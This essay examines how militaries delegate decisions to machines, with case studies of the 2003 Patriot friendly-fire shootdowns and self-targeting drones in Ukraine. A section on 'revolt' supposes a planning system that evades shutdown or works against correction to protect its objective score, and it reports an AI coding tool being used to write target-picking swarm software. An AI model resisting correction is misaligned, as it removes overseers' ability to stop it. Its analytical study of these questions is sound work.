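# Handing Battlefield and Production Decisions to Machines: Revolt or Malfunction?

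## What it means to hand a military or industrial decision to a machine

Armed forces and the industries that supply them let machines make a growing number of choices that people used to make, such as which blip on a radar screen is a threat, which building belongs on a target list, and which spare part to order. Some of this is old. The US Navy has carried the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that can shoot at incoming missiles by itself, since 1980, as Horowitz recounts in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Israel's Harpy drone, which finds and destroys enemy radars, dates from the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. People disagree about how such machines go wrong. Some expect them to turn on their operators one day, while others expect them to break, misread a sensor or follow a badly written rule, as machines always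 have. A machine may also sometimes cause harm by correctly carrying out a harmful order.

### Decisions and mere automation

Automation ordinarily means that a machine does a task a person used to do. A delegated decision is a narrower idea, a choice that a machine makes and carries out without a person reviewing that particular choice. A mechanical loader that lifts shells into a gun is automation but does not involve a delegated decision, because the gunner still picks the target. If the gun's computer picks the target and fires without a person reviewing the choice, that decision is delegated.

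The same distinction applies in a repair depot. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes software that forecasts aircraft wear from engine temperatures, flight stresses and old maintenance logs. A technician who reads the forecast and orders a part has made the decision. But if the software places the order and nobody looks at it, people have delegated the decision to it, even if a manager wrote the ordering rule and reads a monthly summary.

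The boundary is unclear for the simplest weapons. A retired officer interviewed in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* treats the landmine as an early weapon with some autonomy. The U.S. Department of Defense's rules on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), exclude mines. That seems reasonable, since a mine explodes under whatever presses on it and doesn't select a target.

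Delegation is also separate from deadliness, since a fully automatic parts order may hurt nobody and an air strike approved by three officers may kill a family. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) treated the two separately in *Beyond Killer Robots*, a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. Support for military uses of AI fell as they became more lethal and as they became more automatic, and it was lowest in every country for fully autonomous lethal force.

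### One missile, three positions for the human

Specialists describe a person's role in terms of a "loop", the cycle of detecting, deciding and acting. Take a missile flying towards a warship. With a human in the loop, the ship's computer tracks the missile and aims the gun, but the gun fires only after an operator approves the shot. With a human on the loop, the gun fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the gun fires by itself and nobody can approve or stop the shot. Any human judgment came earlier, when someone switched the system on.

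How much control a person keeps over a weapon can depend on how much time there is to react. A missile at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers nine kilometres in thirty seconds. One operator might handle one missile in that time, but six from different directions would be much harder. Horowitz explains that operators normally control the Phalanx gun directly, but switch on an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. The hardware stays the same, but the operator moves from in the loop to on the loop, supervising the gun instead of directing it. If the missiles then come too fast for anyone to react, the operator can't use the stop button in time.

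This is why sources classify the same gun differently. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, classifies the Phalanx as out of the loop because a person can't monitor and react nearly as well as the machine. The U.S. Department of Defense has an intermediate category, "operator-supervised", for autonomous weapons designed to let an operator intervene and stop an attack. The entry's approach is more useful for explaining an accident because it considers what a person could do in the seconds available, rather than how engineers built the controls.

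Orders can also change how much control a person has over a weapon. Anduril, an American arms maker, sells a drone called the Altius that can recognise and track targets and, according to Just Security, carry out a whole mission. The company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack, which puts the human in the loop. A change of policy could remove the operator from that decision without any change to the drone. Enemy jamming could do the same to a drone built to continue alone when it loses its radio link.

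The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the United States classifies autonomy in weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and attacking targets, rather than by technical sophistication.

Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the American directive in 2023, would drop the loop vocabulary. He argues that it suggests continuous supervision, which even ordinary weapons lack, since nobody supervises an unguided shell in flight. He prefers to ask whether an accountable person exercised judgment before authorising force. He has a point about the word, but his question is much better for identifying who is responsible than who could have caught the mistake. A commander who authorised a missile's launch may be answerable for what it hits even if he had no chance to see its seeker lock onto the wrong aircraft.

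### Software that only proposes

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system proposes targets or actions. Formally, a person must approve each one, which makes this arrangement sound safer.

Wood and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets carry different dangers. With most autonomous weapons, the worry is whether they work reliably. Targeting software lets people offload the moral and legal responsibility for choosing whom to attack, even though they still formally approve the choice.

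The value of human approval depends on what the person approving can check. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion forum, describes a scenario in which a commander receives a strike recommendation at 2:47 in the morning and has ninety seconds to authorise it. An allied intelligence cell built the case over sixteen hours, an ally supplied the model, and the screen shows a confidence of 0.94. The legal officer gets thirty seconds. The strike goes well, but the author attributes this to luck because the commander had to invent a procedure on the spot.

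Review is nominal when a person formally approves a decision but does so too quickly, or with too little information, to catch errors. Jungherr and colleagues say that real control would require the person to understand what the system is doing, follow it as it happens, be able to step in, and answer for the result. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

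A machine can also shape a decision before an officer approves it. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, considers agents that combine battlefield data and are built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Told that a hostage may be in one of several trucks, such an agent can choose which sensors to consult, settle conflicts between their readings and decide when it has enough evidence. The officer then approves or rejects a conclusion based on evidence the agent selected. Davidovic concludes that human judgment in that part of the process becomes ineffectual. Commanders have always relied on staff who filter what reaches them, but they can question a staff officer and hold that officer to account. A system whose intermediate choices a person could inspect in the time available would better address Davidovic's concern, though that time may be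 only ninety seconds.

So a decision-support system can contain delegated decisions, and American policy on these systems is moving in two directions. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a House committee's draft defence bill would extend the autonomous-weapons directive to mission planning. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), relying on Bloomberg's account of internal documents, reports that the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets.

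### Why people delegate

Speed is the reason soldiers give most readily for handing decisions to machines. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer stated in a sworn declaration, which Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, that American forces used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes. Many staffs work in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone looked at a given target, but it gives an idea of how quickly targets have to be reviewed.

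The need for speed comes from the volume of data. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts.

Jammed radio links give militaries a different kind of reason to hand decisions to machines. A remotely piloted drone is of little use once the enemy cuts the signal, and the Congressional Research Service expects lethal autonomous weapons to be used where communications are poor or absent. Wood and colleagues describe how Ukrainian firms already sell modules for "last mile" autonomy that guide a drone through its final approach after the link fails. The machine takes over because the pilot can no longer control the drone, whether or not anyone thinks the machine is a better judge.

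Operators are also scarce, and war kills them. Pilotless aircraft keep pilots out of danger, and Anduril advertises whole teams of drones commanded by one person. Wood and colleagues point out that commanding more machines, and more sophisticated ones, adds to the commander's mental load. Part of the saving in people therefore comes from giving each machine less attention. On the industrial side, maintenance takes up many personnel, and more as aircraft grow complicated. Software that schedules repairs could free some of them.

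A country may also hand decisions to machines because it fears that a rival will do so first. The Congressional Research Service notes that American officials have said competitors could compel the United States to build lethal autonomous weapons. Ross Coffman, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI. The article offers no evidence beyond his word, but the belief alone is enough to drive a race. The public may reason in a similar way. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw more risk in AI to support its military use less, but found that they supported it more. The researchers suggest that some respondents take the risk as a sign of strategic necessity.

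These reasons justify different amounts of delegation. Too much data is a reason to let software sort it, but only a broken radio link or an attack too fast for human reflexes is a reason to let software fire.

### Six ways to do harm

The simplest way for the ship's gun to do harm in automatic mode is through misclassification or a fault, such as when the computer mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile or a sensor breaks. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, cited this kind of risk early in 2026 when he refused the Pentagon unrestricted access to the company's models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he said frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Wood and colleagues voice a similar doubt about a South Korean anti-tank missile whose targeting software learned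 from more than 800,000 image frames, which they calculate would make less than ten hours of film. The comparison is a bit unfair, because well-chosen stills vary far more than neighbouring frames of a film, but it does show that a large number of training images is little evidence of reliability.

When an operator must approve a machine's decisions, another failure becomes possible, which is uncritical acceptance. The computer may label a track hostile and the operator may agree, even though the track is climbing like an airliner. This tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it is called automation bias. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) classed over-reliance on automation as "misuse" and linked it to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. They also listed the machine's reliability among the things that affect how people monitor it. If a system has been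 right ninety-nine times, its operator has decent grounds to stop checking, and a false hundredth alarm looks like the rest. If the operator approves everything, the pair makes as many errors as the machine would alone.

Harm can also come from interactions between systems that are each working as designed. For example, one ship's gun might fire at a missile, and a second ship's computer might classify the shells as an attack and fire too. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accidents" for accidents that complex, fast systems make likely. In a supply chain, a buyer's software may respond to late deliveries by ordering extra, while the supplier's software treats the extra orders as real demand and lengthens its delivery times.

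A misspecified objective is a goal or score that, when pursued faithfully, rewards something its designers did not want. A gun scored only on intercepted missiles does best by firing at anything that might be one. Parts software with a heavy penalty for empty shelves fills warehouses with parts nobody needs. Agents that set their own intermediate goals have more ways to go wrong like this. Davidovic imagines one ordered to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", which breaks the order into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes, without waiting for a person.

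A system resists correction when it acts to defeat its operators' attempts to stop or redirect it, for instance by working around the off switch or concealing what it does. A missile that nobody can recall and a gun with a broken switch are not resisting correction, because neither acts to defeat those attempts.

Finally, the machine may carry out a harmful order exactly as given, as when someone directs the gun at a fishing boat and it hits the boat. An article in The Cove ends by reminding Australian officers, "You can say no." Where people have delegated the decision, there may be no officer at that point to refuse.

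### Which of these is a revolt?

Most people would call misclassification, uncritical acceptance and bad interactions malfunctions. Malfunction here means harm from error, faulty data, bad design or unforeseen interaction, with no persistent wrong aim behind it. Including a careless operator broadens the word slightly, but the U.S. Department of Defense similarly uses "failure" to include human error and faulty interaction between people and machines.

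Revolt here means that a machine persistently pursues an aim its operators reject, even when they try to correct it. The machine need not be conscious or hate anyone. *Warfare* sets a higher bar for a machine that acts "on its own accord", requiring something akin to moral agency, and holds that no such weapon exists. That may be so, but a program could evade shutdown without moral agency, and experiments can check whether it does.

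The misspecified objective is the disputed case because it can be described as either malfunction or revolt. People who call it malfunction say that the designers wrote the score, the machine maximised it, and the remedy is a better score. People who see the beginnings of revolt answer that the machine is already pursuing something its operators reject, and that a system able to plan ahead could find that correction lowers its score and so have a reason to prevent it. Which description is right depends on what happens when operators first make a serious attempt to correct the machine. Malfunction is a fair name if the behaviour follows the rewritten score, but a system that works against the rewriting is in revolt.

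A machine that faithfully carries out a harmful order has neither revolted nor malfunctioned. It made no error and did not depart from anyone's aim, and calling the result a malfunction would excuse whoever gave the order.

Three questions, then, for any case in which a delegated decision ended badly:

1. Which decision did people delegate, and what review remained?
2. What failed?
3. Did the system persistently pursue an aim its operators rejected?

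The question about persistence is the hardest to answer from a single event. One wrong shot could result from a bad sensor, a bad score or a bad order. Telling these apart requires a record of what the system did over time and how it responded when someone tried to stop it.

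## The Patriot missile batteries of 2003: automated defence that shot down friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, launchers, and a control station where soldiers watch radar tracks on a screen. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that an operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley is a US Army psychologist who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men aboard. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery.

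### A Tornado coming home

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Tornado bombers were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile struck it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry, which drew on the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from American witnesses.

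The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their computer sorted radar tracks by flight profile and other features, which, according to an article in The Cove, included speed, altitude and angle of descent. When the Tornado began to descend, its profile matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, so the screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat.

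A radio system called IFF ("identification friend or foe") should have caught the mistake. The battery sends a signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. This battery sent its signal in Mode 4, the encrypted version, and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that some power failures set off no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the transponder successfully before the flight. The RAF had a procedure for returning with a broken transponder, but the crew thought theirs was working, so they had no reason to follow it.

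Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery. The inquiry suspected that poor communications were part of the reason. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They had no data link and could not see the wider picture of who was flying where.

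The crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove gives three minutes from classification to impact, which presumably includes the interceptor's flight. In that minute they could check the symbol and the silent transponder, and both indicated a missile. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they believed a missile was about to hit them, and they had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision, according to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018).

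An officer made the decision to fire, but had almost no way to check the label the software had assigned. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

### An F-16 fires back, and a missile that wasn't there

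On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Air Force said he had not known the radar was a Patriot. Another pilot complained in The National Interest's *Fact* that the Patriots had been "locking us up on a regular basis".

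This time a pilot fired the mistaken shot, which shows that people can misidentify a friend even when software doesn't choose the target. Automation may still have started the exchange. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, a former Pentagon testing chief said that a Patriot's radar in automatic mode may lock on without any action by an operator. If the cockpit had also had an automated system, this could have been a very small flash war.

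After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were passing near Karbala on their way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. One battery reported an incoming missile to the command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, reported a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", according to the official summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

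The officer directing the batteries then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare the launchers. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. According to the official summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. That describes the effect of the order but, if Hawley is right, not what the officer meant.

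Hawley says that there was no ballistic missile, only a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile and found the F/A-18. According to the official summary, however, the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) recounts an explanation by the physicist Theodore Postol that would account for both versions. When Patriot radars positioned close together follow the same aircraft, their pulses can create false missile tracks. If that happened here, both batteries' reports came from the same interference, so the second did not confirm that there was a missile.

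Some crews already knew about false tracks. One witness remembers officers staring at their screens in a Patriot command post when a technician from Raytheon, the main contractor, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" The account is reprinted in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on such failures.

NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the inquiry also found soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, though its public summary did not specify which. Central Command disciplined nobody. Hawley writes that an Army board had recommended reprimanding the directing officer for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

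### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, compared the shootdowns with the size of the air campaign. In thirty days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,500 friendly flights for each missile, which the Board rounded to 4,000 to 1.

With such a ratio, even very accurate software raises many false alarms. Suppose it mislabels one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. Over the campaign that gives

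41,000 × 1/10,000 = 4.1 false targets.

If the software also detects all nine real missiles, it raises about 13 alarms, and 4.1 of these, or 31%, are friendly aircraft. An operator who knows that the software correctly identifies 99.99% of friendly flights may well trust an alarm, even though nearly one in three is false.

| Friendly flights mislabelled | Expected false targets | Share of alarms that are false |
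|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 4% |

Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights. Hawley counts these as two of eleven engagements, or 18%. Ding counts three of twelve by including the F-16 incident, but no Patriot fired in it, so Hawley's figure is a better measure of the share of shots that were mistaken.

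Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews also left six real missiles alone because of where they were going to land. Adding these to the nine they engaged gives fifteen real missiles and lowers the share of false alarms in the middle row from 31% to 21%. There were about 60 batteries, and several could track the same aircraft. The Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions, so the error rate per sighting had to be far below one in 10,000 to keep false alarms down to four.

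The odds were much worse for the anti-radiation missile symbol that the Patriot crew saw before shooting down the Tornado. These missiles usually come from aircraft, and the Los Angeles Times reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. With almost no real ones to detect, almost every such symbol was going to be false, however good the software was. Planners could have told the crews this once it was clear that the Iraqi air force was not flying.

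The Board concluded that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust it, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same four false targets would have made up fewer than one in 200 alarms, and hesitating over each alarm could have led to more deaths than it prevented.

### Were the accidents inevitable?

Perrow's theory is that normal accidents are unavoidable, however careful people are, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complex means that the parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled means that one step follows another too fast for anyone to intervene. Ding explains why it is difficult to organise a crew for both. Tight coupling calls for central control, because a small mishap can spread quickly, but complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot who understand what is happening.

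The rival theory starts from organisations that have few accidents despite running dangerous technology such as nuclear submarines, aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations. Their staff study small failures before they become large ones and defer to whoever has the most experience. They also move authority between headquarters and the people on the spot as the situation requires. On this view accidents can be avoided, but only with constant, expensive effort.

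The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory well. Commanders added the standby rule to make the batteries safer, but it interacted with automatic mode so that an order to get ready caused a battery to fire. The Tornado shootdown is a weaker example. Its crew died only because several faults occurred together, but the central fault was already known. Ding cites Scharre's finding that operational tests had shown that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the problem or included it in operator training.

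High-reliability theory would predict that neglect in a careless organisation, and *Army of None* describes a more careful one. The US Navy's Aegis system, which controls a warship's radar and missiles, can also fire automatically. But officers write and test its rules for each deployment, and only the captain, or someone he authorises in writing, can activate them. The captain whom Scharre watched demonstrate the system had eighteen years' experience when he took command. Even in automatic mode, his crew kept a hand on a key that cuts power to the weapons.

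Scharre wrote in 2018 that Aegis ships had gone nearly thirty years without another accident like the *Vincennes*'s shootdown of an Iranian airliner in 1988. That record ended in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet that its crew had mistaken for a cruise missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reconstructs the event from the official investigation. One shootdown in decades of deployments is still compatible with high reliability, but it suggests that the Navy's habits reduce such accidents without eliminating them.

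Ding doubts that better operators would have helped the Patriot much, because they had so little time and information to overrule the computer. This seems too pessimistic for the Tornado shootdown, where an experienced officer might have known to wait. The British inquiry judged that a crew with a better picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft, and that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado.

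Hawley accepts both theories. He calls the shootdowns normal accidents and says that Patriot units were not high-reliability organisations and still are not. He told Scharre that the Army judges Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they keep ready, so harder training can make a commander look worse. Long quiet shifts add to the problem, and an Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

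### The same mistake in every battery

A lieutenant who misreads a screen makes one mistake in one place, whereas a software flaw is present wherever the software runs. Scharre bases his argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) on this difference. He uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a system can do from when it starts to fail until a person corrects it. This depends on how dangerous the task is, where the system operates and how long correction takes.

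A fault in an autonomous weapon could do more damage than human error even if it were no more common. If a person must approve every shot, the weapon stops after each one and the operator can notice that something is wrong. An autonomous weapon with the same fault could keep firing until it ran out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type could make the same error at the same time, which is why Scharre warns of "mass fratricide", meaning large numbers of weapons attacking their own side.

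The events of 2003 partly support Scharre's argument. The broad criteria were programmed into the Patriot, so another battery would probably have given the Tornado the same label. In the F/A-18 case, two batteries went wrong together, and people took the repetition as evidence that they were right. Human approval was a poor fail-safe for the first aircraft. Scharre values it for preventing the loss of a second and third, and here it worked only partly. Commanders responded to the Tornado's loss within days, but their remedy left the batteries in automatic mode.

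### Decisions made years earlier

Both of the older theories focus on what happens once a weapon is in service. Ding, a political scientist writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, looks earlier, at how the US military buys software. The military has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its users test it near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

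Ding argues that this causes accidents in three ways. Designers who seldom talk to users produce confusing screens. They also miss dangers that users would have spotted. And when late tests reveal a danger, nobody wants to pay for a redesign. The Patriot had provided an example in 1991, when a timing error let an Iraqi missile hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. The error grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about it and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long.

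His first full case is the *Vincennes*. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display gave no rate of climb, so an operator had to work it out during the battle by comparing altitudes taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, told Ding that he had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-climb indicator in the 1970s. Jaffe also said the Navy reviewed the software specification in one meeting of a few hours.

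Ding reports that Jaffe's managers had their own reasons: display space was limited, more numbers could overload the operators, and the radar's wide beam made the calculation unreliable. Aegis may also have contributed by automatically giving the airliner a new track number and assigning its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would then have learned that the aircraft was descending. That sounds like one of Perrow's freak interactions, but Ding argues that good software would at least have alerted the operator to the change.

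*Army of None* blames the *Vincennes* shootdown on human error and suggests that more automation might have prevented it, since the airliner was on a commercial route with its transponder working. The two readings are more similar than they seem, because a rate-of-climb indicator is a small piece of automation. It does a calculation that people do badly under fire, while people still decide whether to shoot.

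Ding's account of the Patriot relies heavily on Hawley, who traces the problem to Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the 1970s. Engineers adapted the logic of the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, which was built for nuclear war at the edge of space, where no airliners or friendly bombers fly. The Patriot works lower down, in crowded skies, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned the Army about relying on this mode. After the shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

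Ding's remaining cases are the destroyer USS John S. McCain and the Kabul airlift. The McCain hit a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, after its crew lost track of which station controlled the steering and propellers on a touch-screen system. During the 2021 evacuation of more than 120,000 people from Kabul, an Air Force software team that worked closely with users repaired an overloaded flight-planning program within twelve hours.

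These cases show how a known flaw can survive into service, which explains more about the loss of the Tornado than an unforeseeable interaction does. They are weaker evidence that the waterfall process makes accidents more frequent. All three accidents involved waterfall software and the one success did not, but the success was a scheduling tool, which isn't directly comparable to a missile battery. Ding admits that the tool's benefits are proven for only one mission. A fairer test would compare similar weapons built by different processes.

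Ding's explanation also doesn't cover everything that went wrong in 2003. Changing how Raytheon wrote software would not have repaired the Tornado's transponder or delivered the battery's missing communications equipment. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 identification had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and remained puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Ding attributes the failure to fix it to the Patriot's development, but half of the identification system is in the aircraft.

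### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask, and Hawley says the rule in effect took the Patriot out of the war. The Patriot launched nothing more in the campaign, and luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

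The friendly-fire shootdowns were malfunctions rather than a revolt. The software applied its criteria and firing mode as designed, and nothing, including the batteries' response to the restriction, suggests that it worked against the people who restrained it. Training that encouraged automation bias made the malfunctions worse.

The British inquiry led to recommendations that every aircraft test its transponder with a controller after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board asked for safe return corridors and more operator control over the Patriot. The US Army added satellite radio at battalion level and improved the software that classifies tracks. It also put incidents like those of 2003 into training and taught operators to question the computer's labels. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that the system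 can be wrong. But he found that training was not much longer, that soldiers still moved on before they became expert, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

The 2003 shootdowns can also make people too quick to blame a Patriot. On 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es, whose six crew members all survived. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treated a Patriot as the likely cause while the investigation was still open. But people familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the suspect was a piloted Kuwaiti fighter (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that in May the United States approved an emergency sale to Kuwait of a command system that links air defences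 into one network, including new IFF equipment.

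## Drones that chose their own targets in Ukraine, 2024 and 2026

The Patriot crews of 2003 had about a minute to doubt what their screens showed, but the operators of a drone with no radio link have no time after launch, because they can't see what it is approaching or call it back. A Ukrainian drone maker says that such drones, with software picking the targets, killed Russian soldiers in 2024. There is better evidence that a Russian drone of this kind killed three civilians in July 2026.

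### How a self-targeting drone works

Before launch, the operators choose where the drone should go and what kind of object it should attack, and load pictures of the ground along the route. In flight, a small computer works out the drone's position by matching the view from its camera to the stored pictures. Jamming satellite navigation doesn't affect this method.

*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian autonomous weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, traces the method to American Tomahawk cruise missiles of the 1980s. The version on Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kilograms and uses an Intel 386, a processor from the same decade. A hobbyist's computer the size of a credit card can now do the same job, and Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, puts its price at about $100.

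The drone needs a detector as it nears its destination. This is a program that finds certain kinds of object in the camera's picture. Developers train it on thousands of images until it can recognise categories such as "military truck" or "person". Because it learns the pattern from examples, it can recognise a truck it has never seen, but nobody can fully predict what else it will mistake for a truck. A detector usually gives each object a score, and its designers choose how high the score must be before the drone attacks. Lowering that threshold makes the drone miss fewer of the right objects but hit more of the wrong ones. Once the software has selected an object, it steers the drone to keep that object in view until impact.

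In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, offers the example of an operator who shows a drone what a warehouse looks like, gives it a direction and tells it to attack the first warehouse it sees.

With the "last mile" guidance that both armies already use, a pilot watching the video still picks the target, such as a particular truck. The software only keeps the drone on course for that target, even if jamming then cuts the link. Ukraine's Defence Ministry tested such modules on moving ground targets in September 2026 so that it could buy the best ones quickly, according to Центр журналистских расследований's *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением* (2026).

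| Guidance | What picks the object to hit | Last chance for a person to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Preset coordinates | A planner, before launch | Launch |
| Remote piloting | A pilot, during the flight | Just before impact, if the link holds |
| "Last mile" | A pilot, near the target | Lock-on, or later if the link holds |
| Self-targeting with no link | The onboard software | Launch |

Neither a self-targeting drone nor one with preset coordinates can be recalled. But a planner who enters coordinates knows which spot the drone is supposed to hit, while one who loads a detector knows only what kind of object it is supposed to hit.

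Drones with last-mile guidance need little more engineering to choose their own targets. Molfar and AIN note that somewhat more expensive computers, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, can already find and classify targets by themselves. In theory a person then confirms the choice, but an army can drop that step without changing the drone, as it can with Anduril's Altius. Programmers can also get help from AI. DroneXL reports that, according to Anthropic, a freelance Russian team used the AI company's coding tool to write drone-swarm software that picks targets, including people, with no human veto.

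Jamming and the loss of pilots already push armies towards autonomy, and Molfar and AIN give another reason. Drones that choose their own targets can hunt moving vehicles far behind the front without a satellite network or a chain of radio relays.

### The test near Chasiv Yar

The account of the 2024 test first appeared in *New Scientist* on 10 June 2026, in an article by Matthew Sparkes that Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises. Sparkes's source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, said that Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters (small drones with four rotors) towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to dev.ua, the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which the software searched a set area for targets.

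People chose the area and gave the quadcopters a very simple rule. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." The quadcopters sent back no video. Operators later flew piloted drones over the area, found that a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck had been hit, and concluded that the quadcopters were responsible.

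That conclusion may be right, but other weapons were also killing people around Chasiv Yar, and seeing a body from the air doesn't establish which weapon killed the person. If each hit took one quadcopter, about seven are unaccounted for. They may have crashed, missed, or struck something that nobody checked.

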